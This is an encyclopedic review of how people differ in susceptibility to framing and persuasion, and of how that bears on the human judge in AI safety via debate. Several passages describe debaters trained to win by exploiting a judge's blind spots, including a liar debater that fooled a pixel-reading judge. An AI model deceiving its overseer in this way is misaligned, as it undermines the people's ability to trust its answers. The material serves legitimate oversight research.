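# Individual differences in susceptibility to framing and persuasion

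## Framing, persuasion and the human judge in AI debate

Susceptibility to framing and persuasion is how much a person's judgment changes when someone rewords a question or argues for one of its answers. Psychologists have studied both effects for decades, mostly as averages over groups, but people within those groups differ a good deal. Researchers have tried to predict these differences from traits such as a liking for hard thinking or skill with numbers. The differences now have practical importance for AI safety because, under one proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. The proposal's success depends on how that person responds to arguments.

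### The disease problem

A framing effect is a change in choice or judgment caused by describing the same facts in different words. The standard example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). University students imagined an outbreak likely to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

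| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is: 28% chose it |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die: 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die: 78% chose it |

Support for the certain programme fell by 50 percentage points when its outcome was described as 400 deaths instead of 200 people saved out of 600, although the two outcomes are the same and each gamble also saves 200 people on average. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They thought people would want their preferences not to depend on the frame, even if they often can't say which of the two conflicting choices to give up.

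Their explanation, prospect theory, is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The word "saved" makes survivors into gains, and the word "die" makes the dead into losses. The subjective value *v* flattens out as the numbers grow, in both directions. So 200 saved lives feel like more than a third of 600 saved lives, *v*(200) > ⅓*v*(600), which favours the certain programme. Likewise 400 deaths feel worse than two thirds of 600 deaths, *v*(−400) < ⅔*v*(−600), which favours the gamble. (The full theory also distorts the probabilities. The two inequalities leave them alone.)

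One objection is that the two wordings aren't equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200. Most earlier studies that spelled out both halves of each option found that the effect disappeared. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) found that some of the effect remained, but only 97 participants had chosen between fully described options. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, 477 of them in the fully described condition, and still found the effect. Incomplete wording therefore probably explains only part of the classic result.

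Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, points out that roughly a quarter of participants show no framing effect and that hardly anyone seems to care about this. The share unaffected in the original experiment could well be higher. Different people read each version, so the data can't show whether any individual would switch choices between versions. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the percentages in the table fit any share of switchers between 50 and 72 percent.

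### Where framing ends and persuasion begins

The disease problem changes only the wording, not the facts, whereas persuasion adds something, such as a reason or a piece of evidence. Much of what researchers call framing is persuasion by this definition. Kühberger separates equivalency framing, as in the disease problem, from emphasis framing, which brings forward a different side of an issue. In the strict sense, "framing effect" covers only the equivalency kind. Emphasis framing might present government aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a spending problem, and each consideration might reasonably count. By one tally that Kühberger cites, about 60 percent of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007 used emphasis framing and only about 20 percent used equivalency framing.

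The strict sense of framing is worth keeping because it separates two kinds of change that should be judged differently. Someone whose choice flips between equivalent wordings has been inconsistent, whichever answer is better. But when someone changes their mind after hearing a new argument, they may have learned something or been misled, and the change alone doesn't show which.

Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, regard framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information, rather than as inconsistency. This is plausible in ordinary conversation, where a doctor who chooses to talk about survival rates may well be hinting at a recommendation. It is a weaker defence of a debate judge who is swayed by framing, because each side picks its words to win.

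### Four traits

Four traits come up again and again in attempts to predict who moves.

Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Researchers measure it by self-report, usually with a questionnaire in which people rate their agreement with 18 statements, such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun", from −4 to +4. Half of the statements, including that one, are scored in reverse, and totals run from −72 to +72, according to the Wabash National Study's *The Need for Cognition Scale*. A high score means that a person reports liking to think, but it is not direct evidence that they think well.

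Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check and override a tempting wrong answer. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced a three-question test of it. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. The answer that comes to mind first is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. Unlike the need for cognition scale, which relies on self-report, this test measures performance.

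Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. A typical test question is how many times a fair die will come up even in 1,000 rolls (about 500). The bat-and-ball question also takes some arithmetic, so the two tests overlap, and a correlation with either one is hard to attribute to a single trait.

Domain expertise is knowledge and experience in the field a question belongs to. It has no standard test, because the questions would have to change with the field. Researchers usually measure it by qualifications, years of practice or a quiz on the subject. It is also an odd trait to rely on for supervising AI, because proposals for doing so are aimed at questions on which the AI systems know more than any available person.

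### AI debate and its judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed AI debate. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare everything about the two places, because the debaters look for the point that decides the choice.

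All this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim. They also prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be far larger than the class such a judge could solve alone. But the judge in the proof is an algorithm that makes no errors. People do make errors, and later theorists have tried to state formally how many a debate can tolerate.

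A debater trained to win learns whatever persuades its particular judge. The 2018 paper includes a small demonstration of this, in which the judge was a neural network that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 percent of the images. The lies that still worked were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the rules let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels. Still, something similar should happen to any judge with a blind spot, because a debater trained to win will target a weakness that random evidence would hit only occasionally.

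### What Irving and Askell asked

Machine learning researchers are not trained to study whether people are good enough judges of AI debates. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell asked psychologists and other social scientists for help. They suggested experiments in which people play both debaters and the judge, since AI systems of the time could not hold a real debate. Several of their questions concern differences between judges.

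Researchers could try to tell good judges from bad ones by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time to think, or known experts. Ideally this filter would work without known answers, because debate is meant for questions whose answers can't be checked independently, but researchers would need known answers to test the filter. Irving and Askell did not assume that a good filter exists, and they worried that one might bias the choice of judges. Still, there was some reason to look for one, because Stanovich and West, whose work the 2018 paper had already cited, could partly predict belief bias (the habit of rating an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion) from measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness.

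Irving and Askell also asked whether judging skill carries across subjects. They thought skill in weighing arguments might transfer between fields even though knowledge often does not, in which case a good judge would be different from a domain expert. But if someone who judges physics debates well is no better than average on law, there is little reason to trust them on questions nobody has asked yet.

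They asked which kinds of training work best, such as practice, peer review, debiasing exercises or argument mapping. Their model was the superforecasters, amateurs who predict world events unusually well year after year. They hoped researchers could find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

All of this is hard to measure, because judges need to be tested against debaters who are very skilled, including at lying. Human debaters may lie badly because they lack practice or dislike doing it, and then honest debaters win and the judges look better than they are. A wrong verdict also isn't always the judge's fault. In one of Irving and Askell's informal trials, two experts debated a point in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second trial, the judge could ask questions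 throughout, and all the judges, including those who only read the transcript, picked the truthful side.

### The threshold guess

Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once somebody exposes the bias could reach better verdicts than they would have alone. But if the judge welcomes whatever confirms the bias, debaters would win by supplying it, and the verdicts would be worse. If that is right, debate helps when judges are above some threshold of ability and does harm when they are below it.

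Condorcet's jury theorem, which they mention in connection with teams of judges, has an exact threshold of this kind, at 50 percent accuracy for each judge. If three people judge independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 64.8 percent of the time, but if each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 percent of the time.

Nobody has such a proof for debate, and Irving and Askell called their model "only intuition". They said the region between clear help and clear harm could be very wide, and they did not know which side of the threshold most people are on. They also said the threshold could differ so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. This last doubt bears most directly on screening, because a single test score is much less useful for sorting judges if the threshold varies by question.

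The bar may also depend on the format of the debate. In early experiments on *QuALITY*, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, one or two turns of debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that debate did help on the same kind of question. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts that the 2023 team attributed the difference to longer debates, judges who could not read the story at all, and letting judges question the debaters. All three are features of the set-up rather than traits of the judges.

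### Resistance and discrimination

A good judge is moved by sound arguments and not by unsound ones. This ability, discrimination, is different from resistance, because a judge whom nobody can sway is unmoved by sound arguments too.

Suppose one judge accepts 10 percent of sound arguments and 10 percent of unsound ones, and another accepts 80 percent of each. The first is stubborn and the second gullible, but their verdicts are equally uninformative because neither responds to the quality of the argument. A third judge, who accepts 80 percent of sound arguments and 30 percent of unsound ones, is much easier to persuade than the stubborn one, but is the only one of the three whose verdicts help distinguish sound arguments from unsound ones.

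Irving and colleagues worried that a judge could fail in two ways. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the opponent may be unable to change the judge's mind, and debaters would then do best to guess the judge's opinions and repeat them. At the other extreme, each new statement changes the judge's mind, and whoever speaks last wins. Irving and colleagues pointed out that this second failure is easy to detect by asking for the judge's opinion at several points in the debate and seeing whether it settles. But a judge who ignores every argument will also pass that check, because their opinion settled before the debate began. The disease problem has the same weakness, since someone who picks the certain programme under both wordings, out of habit and without reading closely, shows no framing effect.

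## How one person's susceptibility is measured

Tversky and Kahneman needed only one answer from each student to show that the wording of the disease problem matters. The 50-point gap between their two groups is about ten times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so luck doesn't explain it. But one answer is little evidence of how susceptible any one student is. A student who picked the certain programme after reading about lives saved may have responded to the word "saved", or may prefer certainty whatever the wording.

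### One frame each

In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one version of the problem, so no one gets an individual framing score. Researchers can instead measure a trait in everyone and check whether the gap in responses between the versions is smaller among people who score high on it. This tests whether the trait moderates the group-level framing effect.

Showing that a trait changes the size of a framing effect takes far more people than showing the effect itself. Suppose the 307 students in the original experiment had also taken a numeracy test, and the framing effect was 60 points in the less numerate half and 40 points in the more numerate half. That 20-point difference is large, but it would be only about twice its standard error, because each of the four groups being compared would contain about 77 people. An experiment of that size would usually miss a difference half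 as large.

In *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, Mandel and Kapler (2018) scored each person's susceptibility to framing from a single choice. Participants had a $600 investment that was doing badly, and chose between a certain outcome and a gamble, described in terms of either gains or losses. A choice counted as frame-consistent if it was the certain option under the gain wording or the gamble under the loss wording. Someone who always takes the certain option would therefore look susceptible under the gain wording and resistant under the loss wording. In both experiments, with 190 students and 316 online workers, frame-consistent choices were more common under the gain wording, as one would expect if many people liked certainty. None of the thinking styles that Mandel and Kapler measured predicted frame-consistent choices, but a weak link would have been hard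 to detect with only one choice per person.

### Both frames

In a within-subjects design, each person answers both versions of a framing problem, so each person gets a score. But an alert person may notice that the two versions describe the same problem, remember the earlier answer and repeat it. LeBoeuf and Shafir therefore argued that this design measures the ability to stay consistent across frames rather than the ability to resist a frame on first reading.

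Researchers try to keep participants from noticing that the two versions match by putting them in separate blocks, shuffling the order and filling the time between them with other tasks, or by waiting a week. It isn't clear how much of this is necessary. Berthet and de Gardelle (2023), in *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, a review of 108 studies of individual differences in bias, note that within-subjects designs don't always produce smaller effects, and that participants may not work out what the experimenters are testing even when they see both versions.

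The designs also correspond to different situations. Daniel Kahneman thought that "much of life resembles a between-subjects experiment", since people rarely hear the same facts put both ways. AI debate is a partial exception, because a debater whose opponent cites survival rates has an incentive to cite the death rates. A judge who can recognize that the two descriptions are equivalent would be useful there, even if either one alone would have swayed them. But if the other debater doesn't offer the second description, the judge has to resist a single frame without help.

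### Fourteen pairs of questions

The best-known test of a person's susceptibility to framing is the Resistance to Framing scale, part of the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery (A-DMC) that Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff published in 2007. The scale has 14 pairs of questions. Seven pairs are about risky choices, including the disease problem. In another of these pairs, a client has $6,000 in a falling stock market. One strategy will save $2,000 for certain, and the other has a 33 percent chance of saving everything and a 67 percent chance of saving nothing. The matching question describes the same strategies in terms of what the client will lose.

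The other seven pairs use attribute framing, in which people rate a single thing described either favourably or unfavourably. They might rate the quality of ground beef that is "80% lean" or "20% fat", or say whether they would encourage a relative to have a treatment with a "50% chance of success" or a "50% chance of failure".

People answer on a six-point scale. The score is the absolute difference between the two answers in each pair, averaged over the pairs and subtracted from 5, so a high score means resistance to framing. The 2007 sample of American adults averaged 3.72, so their paired answers differed by an average of 1.28 points out of a possible 5. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because most of the risky-choice questions state only half of each certain option's outcome, as the original disease problem did.

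When susceptibility is scored by absolute differences, someone who clicks at random will look more susceptible than most people, because two random answers on a six-point scale differ by 1.94 points on average. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, prefers directional scoring, which adds movement towards the gamble under the loss wording and subtracts movement the other way. The random clicker then averages zero and looks immune, but so does someone who is strongly affected on every problem in directions that cancel out. Someone who circles 3 throughout looks immune under either method.

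*A reassessment of the Resistance to Framing scale* (Geiger, Vintr and Rachev, 2022) reports that Berthet's own data gave more consistent scores with absolute differences. This does not necessarily favour absolute scoring, because carelessness is probably a fairly steady habit, and a method that counts it as susceptibility will produce more consistent scores.

### How reliable the scores are

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than error. Researchers estimate it from how well a test's questions agree with one another (internal consistency) or how well scores agree when the same people retake the test (retest reliability). A common minimum is 0.70, but most published figures for framing tests are lower. *Validation of the Adult Decision-Making Competence in Slovak students* (Bavolar, 2013) reports its own figures beside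 the 2007 results, and *Accounting for Individual Differences in Decision-Making Competence* (2018) reports figures for an Italian translation.

| Test and sample | Pairs | Internal consistency | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-DMC, American adults, 2007 | 14 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| A-DMC, Slovak students (Bavolar) | 14 | 0.72 | not reported |
| A-DMC, Italian version | 14 | 0.67 | not reported |
| A-DMC, Bulgarian students (Geiger and colleagues) | 14 | 0.46 | not reported |
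| A-DMC, North American students (Geiger and colleagues) | 14 | 0.51 | not reported |
| Berthet, first version | 4 | 0.15 | not reported |
| Berthet, second version | 8 | 0.74 | not reported |

Geiger and colleagues tested 245 Bulgarian and 261 North American students and found that few pairs of questions correlated above 0.10. A student who was swayed by the ground beef wording was hardly more likely than anyone else to be swayed by the stock market wording. In the Bulgarian sample, the scale was also much better at separating very susceptible people from the rest than at telling resistant people apart, so it is poorly suited to picking the most resistant candidates from a capable group.

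Better questions can make a test more reliable. Between Berthet's two versions, reliability rose from 0.15 to 0.74. He doubled the number of pairs and changed the cover stories, so that an accident caused by a driverless vehicle in one frame became a train accident in the other. Doubling the length alone should raise reliability only to about 0.26, so most of the gain probably came from the new stories or the new sample. But consistent answers in one sitting don't guarantee a stable trait. Berthet and de Gardelle list another eight-pair test whose internal consistency was 0.76 and 0.85, but whose retest reliability was only 0.45.

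### Why a difference is noisier than its parts

One person's framing score is hard to measure reliably, partly because it is the difference between two answers that both contain error. Subtracting one answer from the other removes much of what is stable about the person, such as a general liking for gambles, but does not remove the errors.

Take two scores with equal variance and equal reliability *r*, and let *c* be the correlation between them. Set the variance of each to 1. The error in each then has variance 1 − *r*, and because errors don't cancel, the error in the difference has variance 2(1 − *r*). The total variance of the difference is 2(1 − *c*). The reliability of the difference is whatever share of the total is not error:

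1 − (1 − *r*)/(1 − *c*) = (*r* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

If two scores each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.6, the difference between them has a reliability of (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. The reliability falls to 0.33 at a correlation of 0.7 and to zero at 0.8, where the difference varies between people only because of measurement error.

Two fairly reliable measurements can give an unreliable framing score, and the score becomes less reliable as people's answers to the two versions become more alike. The formula holds for signed differences and only loosely for the absolute differences used in the A-DMC, but the same measurement errors affect both.

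### The reliability paradox

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) showed in *The reliability paradox* that an effect which turns up in experiment after experiment is often not a good way to compare people. They gave students seven standard laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. In one, the student presses a key to show which way an arrow points while the arrows above and below it point the same way or the opposite way. People are slower when the arrows conflict, and the effect is measured as the difference in response time. In the first group of students, response times had a reliability of 0.74 with matching arrows and 0.66 with conflicting ones, but the difference between them had a reliability of only 0.40.

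Another task used large letters built out of small ones. On average, people responded faster to the large letter than to the small ones, and by about the same amount in both sessions. But this advantage had zero reliability as a measure of individual differences.

Experimenters want everyone to respond alike, because variation between people makes an average effect harder to detect, whereas trait researchers need people to differ, because reliability is the variance between people divided by that same variance plus error variance. If a rewording moved everybody by exactly one point, any decent experiment would detect the effect, but no test could rank people by their susceptibility to it, since every difference between their scores would be error.

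Framing isn't as extreme as that, because many people show no effect. The paradox also doesn't always hold. Berthet and de Gardelle found that most bias tests with known reliability are above 0.70, though they name framing as one of the exceptions. (Only 14 of the 78 studies that could have reported a reliability did so, and the others may have had worse figures.) *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023) reports that redesigned versions of tasks like the arrow task gave reliable individual scores in under 100 trials. This would be hard to do for framing, because each trial requires reading a paragraph, and almost anyone would notice the manipulation after a few dozen pairs.

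### How noise hides a trait

Unreliable scores also make traits look less important than they are. Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Suppose a trait's true correlation with susceptibility to framing is 0.5. If the trait test has a reliability of 0.85 and the framing test has a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √(0.85 × 0.4), or 0.29. Researchers need about 29 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but about 90 for a correlation of 0.29. A small study that finds no link between a trait and framing is therefore weak evidence that there is none. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) argues that poor reliability also shrinks differences between groups, such as experts and laypeople, so comparing groups does not avoid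 the problem.

Researchers can correct for unreliable measurement by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. When Hedge and colleagues did this for two tests of the ability to hold back a response, a correlation of 0.52 became 0.90. The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the accuracy of the reliability estimates, and researchers shouldn't use the correction to present a long series of weak correlations as strong ones. Still, Geiger and colleagues recommend it to anyone using the A-DMC framing scale.

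It doesn't make a single person's score more precise, however. With the 2007 figures (a standard deviation of 0.61 and a reliability of 0.62), the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.74 points either way. For someone with an average score, that range runs from roughly the 11th to the 89th percentile of the sample. A test this noisy can show whether a trait matters across a few hundred people, but it's a poor basis for choosing between two of them.

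### Asking people about themselves

Self-report questionnaires avoid the subtraction and tend to be more reliable. An impulsivity questionnaire that Hedge and colleagues gave to the same students had retest reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.91. *We will make you like our research* (Modic, Anderson and Palomäki, 2018) presents the nearest equivalent for persuasion, the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale (StP-II). Its purpose was to explain why people fall for scams, but researchers have since used it in experiments with AI advisers.

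StP-II has 54 items in ten subscales, nearly all adapted from older questionnaires. The subscales cover

- forethought, self-control, sensation seeking and attitudes to risk;
- social influence and the wish to be consistent;
- the wish to be unique and the wish to avoid being like others;
- attitudes towards advertising;
- need for cognition.

Among 779 online workers, the full scale had an internal consistency of about 0.95, and the subscales ranged from 0.77 to 0.91. Among 6,609 volunteers recruited through the BBC Future website, internal consistency was 0.82 for the full scale and 0.67 to 0.82 for the subscales. A 30-item short form reached about 0.91 in the first sample.

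All three totals are higher than any figure for the A-DMC framing scale, but nobody taking StP-II is exposed to an argument. High internal consistency means that people describe themselves consistently, but it doesn't show how easily they are persuaded. To check the scale against behaviour, Modic and colleagues asked the volunteers how believable ten kinds of fraud, such as lottery scams and fake security sweeps, had seemed when they first encountered them. The correlation with the StP-II total was 0.25, so the scale accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in how believable people found the frauds. These ratings were also self-reported, from memory, about events up to three years old.

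All ten offers were also fraudulent, so this check bears on resistance but doesn't test the ability to tell good offers from bad. Someone who distrusts every offer would do as well as someone with that ability. Need for cognition is one of the ten StP-II subscales, so any correlation between it and the StP-II total is partly a correlation of the trait with itself.

### Whether resistance carries over

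If people who resist one bias also resisted the others, a noisy framing score would matter less, because researchers could combine many tests into one good measure of general resistance. To check for this pattern, researchers usually use factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that would explain the correlations between tests.

The A-DMC gives the idea some support. Besides framing, it tests people on sunk costs (carrying on with something because of what they have already spent), overconfidence, judging risks consistently, following decision rules and estimating social norms. In Bavolar's sample of 508 Slovak students, a single factor accounted for 40 percent of the variation across the six parts, compared with 30 percent in the 2007 American sample. Six unrelated tests would give about 17 percent, so the parts have something in common, but not a great deal.

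The correlation between resistance to framing and resistance to sunk costs was 0.35 among the Slovak students and −0.01 among the American adults. Measurement noise can't account for the American figure, since correcting a correlation of zero for unreliability leaves it at zero. The Slovak figure could reflect careless answering, which lowers scores on several parts of the battery at once and would by itself make them correlate.

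Batteries with a wider range of biases have mostly done worse. Berthet concluded from earlier studies that correlations between biases are low and that no general factor of susceptibility is apparent, since the analyses found at least two factors. *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* (2015) tested 13 bias tasks in two parallel versions, and by Berthet's account the total scores had reliabilities of only 0.37 and 0.23. However, each task was a single question, which makes a common factor especially hard to detect. Ceschi et al. (2019), in *Dimensions of Decision Making*, suspected that earlier conclusions about the number of factors depended more on the researchers' theories than on the data.

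Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2022), in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, came down in between. They ran two studies and found some evidence for a weak general factor, most of which numeracy and actively open-minded thinking could explain. (The latter is a willingness to weigh evidence against one's own beliefs.)

Their interpretation of the mixed literature is the most plausible. If it is right, a test of general bias resistance would mostly measure those two traits, indirectly and noisily, and researchers would do better to measure the traits directly. They would still have to test resistance to framing and to persuasion separately, because resistance to one bias is only weak evidence of resistance to another.

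## Need for cognition and general persuadability

People high in need for cognition enjoy thinking hard, so they should be less susceptible to framing if frames work because people go with their first reaction. Smith and Levin (1996), in *Need for Cognition and Choice Framing Effects*, reported this pattern in two experiments, one about money and the other about a medical decision. They divided the participants into high and low scorers and gave each person a single frame. In both experiments, only the low scorers showed a framing effect.

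*The differential processing of price in gains and losses* (2000) reports a similar but narrower result. People evaluated price changes expressed in either dollars or percentages. When a loss was combined with a gain, the format affected only people lower in need for cognition, and only when they rated the gain by itself.

Other researchers soon cited need for cognition as an established influence on framing. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, thought this premature, because earlier studies had used only one or two problems each and their results conflicted. They also pointed out that Smith and Levin's high scorers had shown the same tendency as the low scorers, though it wasn't statistically significant. An effect that is significant in one half of a sample but not in the other doesn't show that the halves differ.

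### Seven problems, one frame each

LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 365 Princeton undergraduates a selection from seven framing problems. One was the disease problem, and another was a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer, with results given as survival or death rates. A third asked whether a cut in real wages was fair, and in one version inflation made the cut look like a raise. Each student saw one version of each problem. Half of them also had to give a brief reason for every choice, since some researchers believed that justifying a choice would make people think beyond how the problem was framed.

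LeBoeuf and Shafir found framing effects in all seven problems they tested. In the disease problem, 28 percent chose the gamble under the "saved" wording and 68 percent under the "die" wording. Neither high need for cognition nor having to give reasons reliably reduced the effects. Of the 28 interactions they tested for such a difference, one was significant, about as many as chance would produce. In that one, students who justified their choice between surgery and radiation showed a larger framing effect than those who didn't, which is the opposite of what was expected.

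They then scored each student by the share of answers that went in the direction the frame predicted. Students unaffected by framing would average 0.50. The actual average was 0.63, and the correlation between students' scores and their need for cognition was 0.02.

The margin of error on that correlation is about ±0.10. The personal score is also noisy because it comes from a handful of answers to single frames, and this noise shrinks the correlation. But even if the score's reliability was as low as 0.2, and the need for cognition scale's was 0.85, the most protective correlation within the margin of error, about −0.08, would correspond to a true correlation of about −0.2. So the trait might still give a little protection against a single frame, but probably nothing like the immunity that Smith and Levin reported.

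### Both frames, 50 minutes apart

For their second study, LeBoeuf and Shafir showed 292 students both versions of two problems. One was the disease problem, with about 50 minutes of other tasks between the versions. The other was a choice between two political candidates whose policies stayed the same while the status quo changed from one candidate's position to the other's. Its two versions were about 25 minutes apart. The names of the programmes and candidates also changed between versions, so that students wouldn't recognize a problem by its labels.

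| Gave the same answer under both frames | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 65% | 79% |
| Political candidates | 56% | 68% |
| Both problems | 33% | 52% |

High scorers on need for cognition gave more consistent answers. But when LeBoeuf and Shafir looked only at each student's first answer, they found a framing effect that was no smaller among high scorers. In the disease problem, 25 percent of those who first read about lives saved chose the gamble, compared with 57 percent of those who first read about deaths.

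High scorers were better at matching their second answer to their first. A high scorer who saw the "saved" wording first might pick the certain programme, and pick it again when it was described as 400 deaths. An equally thoughtful student who saw the "die" wording first might gamble both times. Both students are consistent, but the wording they saw first determined which option they stuck with. LeBoeuf and Shafir call this consistency "an artifact of sorts".

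In an AI debate, a judge high in need for cognition may well notice when the two sides describe the same facts in different words. But if the judge still sticks with the answer the first description suggested, the debater who speaks first has an advantage. Nobody has shown that this happens in debates, though swapping the order of the speakers would be an easy way to test it.

### What the extra thinking has to do

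*Decision framing* (Simon, Fagley and Halleran, 2004) reports a first study of 206 people, in which the framing effect disappeared only among those who were high in both need for cognition and mathematical skill. Asking people for their reasons made no difference, which was also the result at Princeton. In a second study, of 257 people, some participants had to write out the options as they would describe them to a friend. The effect disappeared only among participants high in need for cognition who had done this writing.

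The most plausible way to reconcile these results is that need for cognition makes people willing to think but doesn't lead them to consider the description a frame leaves out. To escape the frame in the disease problem, a reader would have to turn "200 people will be saved" into "400 people will die" and then consider both. Someone can think hard about the 200 saved lives without ever doing that subtraction. Skill with numbers might lead a reader to the missing description, as might putting the options into one's own words, and presenting a second frame supplies it directly.

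This account fits some of the results poorly. Princeton students are presumably good at mathematics, so the high scorers among them should have resisted single frames, but they didn't. The account also doesn't explain Smith and Levin's result, since their high scorers had only one frame and no special help. Small samples may explain part of the conflict. If about a quarter of the people in Simon and colleagues' first study were high in both traits, that group had roughly 50 members, or 25 per frame. With one choice per person, the standard error of the framing effect in such a group is about 14 percentage points. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis that found an average effect of 22 points in problems like the disease problem, and an experiment on 50 people would miss an effect of that size more often than not.

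When people see both frames, the results depend on how easily they can notice that the two versions match. In a 2002 study by Levin and colleagues, discussed by LeBoeuf and Shafir, need for cognition no longer predicted consistency when the two versions were separated by a week. In *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, Kakinohana and Pilati (2023) asked 409 Brazilian adults which of two cars to exchange for a more efficient one, with fuel consumption given either as distance per unit of fuel or as fuel per 100 kilometres. The first format is misleading because going from 10 to 20 kilometres per litre looks like a bigger improvement than going from 5 to 10, but saves only 5 litres per 100 kilometres instead of 10. Each person answered once in each format, with litres in one question and cubic metres in the other to disguise the match.

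The format moved answers by 2.27 points on a seven-point scale, a large effect, but its correlation with need for cognition was only 0.04. A score based on one pair of questions is probably unreliable, so this is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. By contrast, Carnevale (2011) found that among people in leadership positions, those higher in need for cognition did better on the framing part of a test of decision-making competence. Such tests normally show people both frames, so the result is what LeBoeuf and Shafir would expect.

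Kühberger's review covers studies of need for cognition and other thinking styles, such as actively open-minded thinking and faith in intuition. He reports scattered significant findings, but no consistent relationship between any of these styles and susceptibility to risky-choice framing. Mandel and Kapler's null results fit this pattern.

Circumstances seem to matter more than dispositions. Kühberger cites experiments in which time pressure made framing effects larger and forced deliberation made them smaller. However, in a 1997 experiment by Sieck and Yates, having to justify a choice reduced the effect only when people first had to think about the problem for 50 minutes, and LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that an 18-point gap remained on the disease problem.

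Framing problems may be too simple to reveal an effect of need for cognition. McElroy, Dickinson and Levin (2020), in *Thinking about decisions*, argue that more thought improves decisions in complex tasks and makes no difference in simple ones. They tested this by comparing people with especially high and low need for cognition, and then by manipulating levels of glucose, the brain's fuel. The disease problem is only a few sentences long, so it gives people who enjoy thinking less to work on than a long argument does.

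### Strong arguments and weak ones

Need for cognition has a better record in persuasion research, where researchers more often study what persuades high scorers than how much they are persuaded. Most of this work uses the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. In the model, people range from hardly doing this to examining everything in the message.

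People who score low on need for cognition rely on cues, such as whether the speaker seems credible or how many arguments there are, while people who score high judge the reasons. Briñol and Petty, in *Individual Differences in Attitude Change*, stress that the same information can work in different ways at different points on the scale. A hurried reader might accept a claim simply because an expert made it, while a careful reader might treat the expert's endorsement as one piece of evidence and ask how much it is worth. The endorsement could also lead the careful reader to have more favourable thoughts about the rest of the message.

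In the model, need for cognition is one of the things that determine how much a person thinks. In a typical experiment, everyone reads a message for the same proposal, but half get strong arguments and half get weak ones. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris did this in 1983 and found that argument quality made more difference to people high in need for cognition. Briñol and Petty describe a consistent pattern in which high scorers form attitudes by analysing the relevant information, while low scorers depend more on cues.

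Strong arguments can persuade people who score high in need for cognition more than low scorers, and weak arguments can persuade them less. This suggests that high scorers are more sensitive to argument quality, not more resistant to persuasion in general. An experiment could therefore make them look gullible if it used only strong arguments, or stubborn if it used only weak ones.

In these experiments, however, a "strong" argument is one that prompts mostly favourable thoughts, which researchers usually check beforehand by testing it on other readers. One set of messages from Petty and Cacioppo's research argued that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The strong version cited evidence such as improved test scores at universities with such exams. The weak version offered reasons such as that a friend of the author had taken one and now had a prestigious academic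 job.

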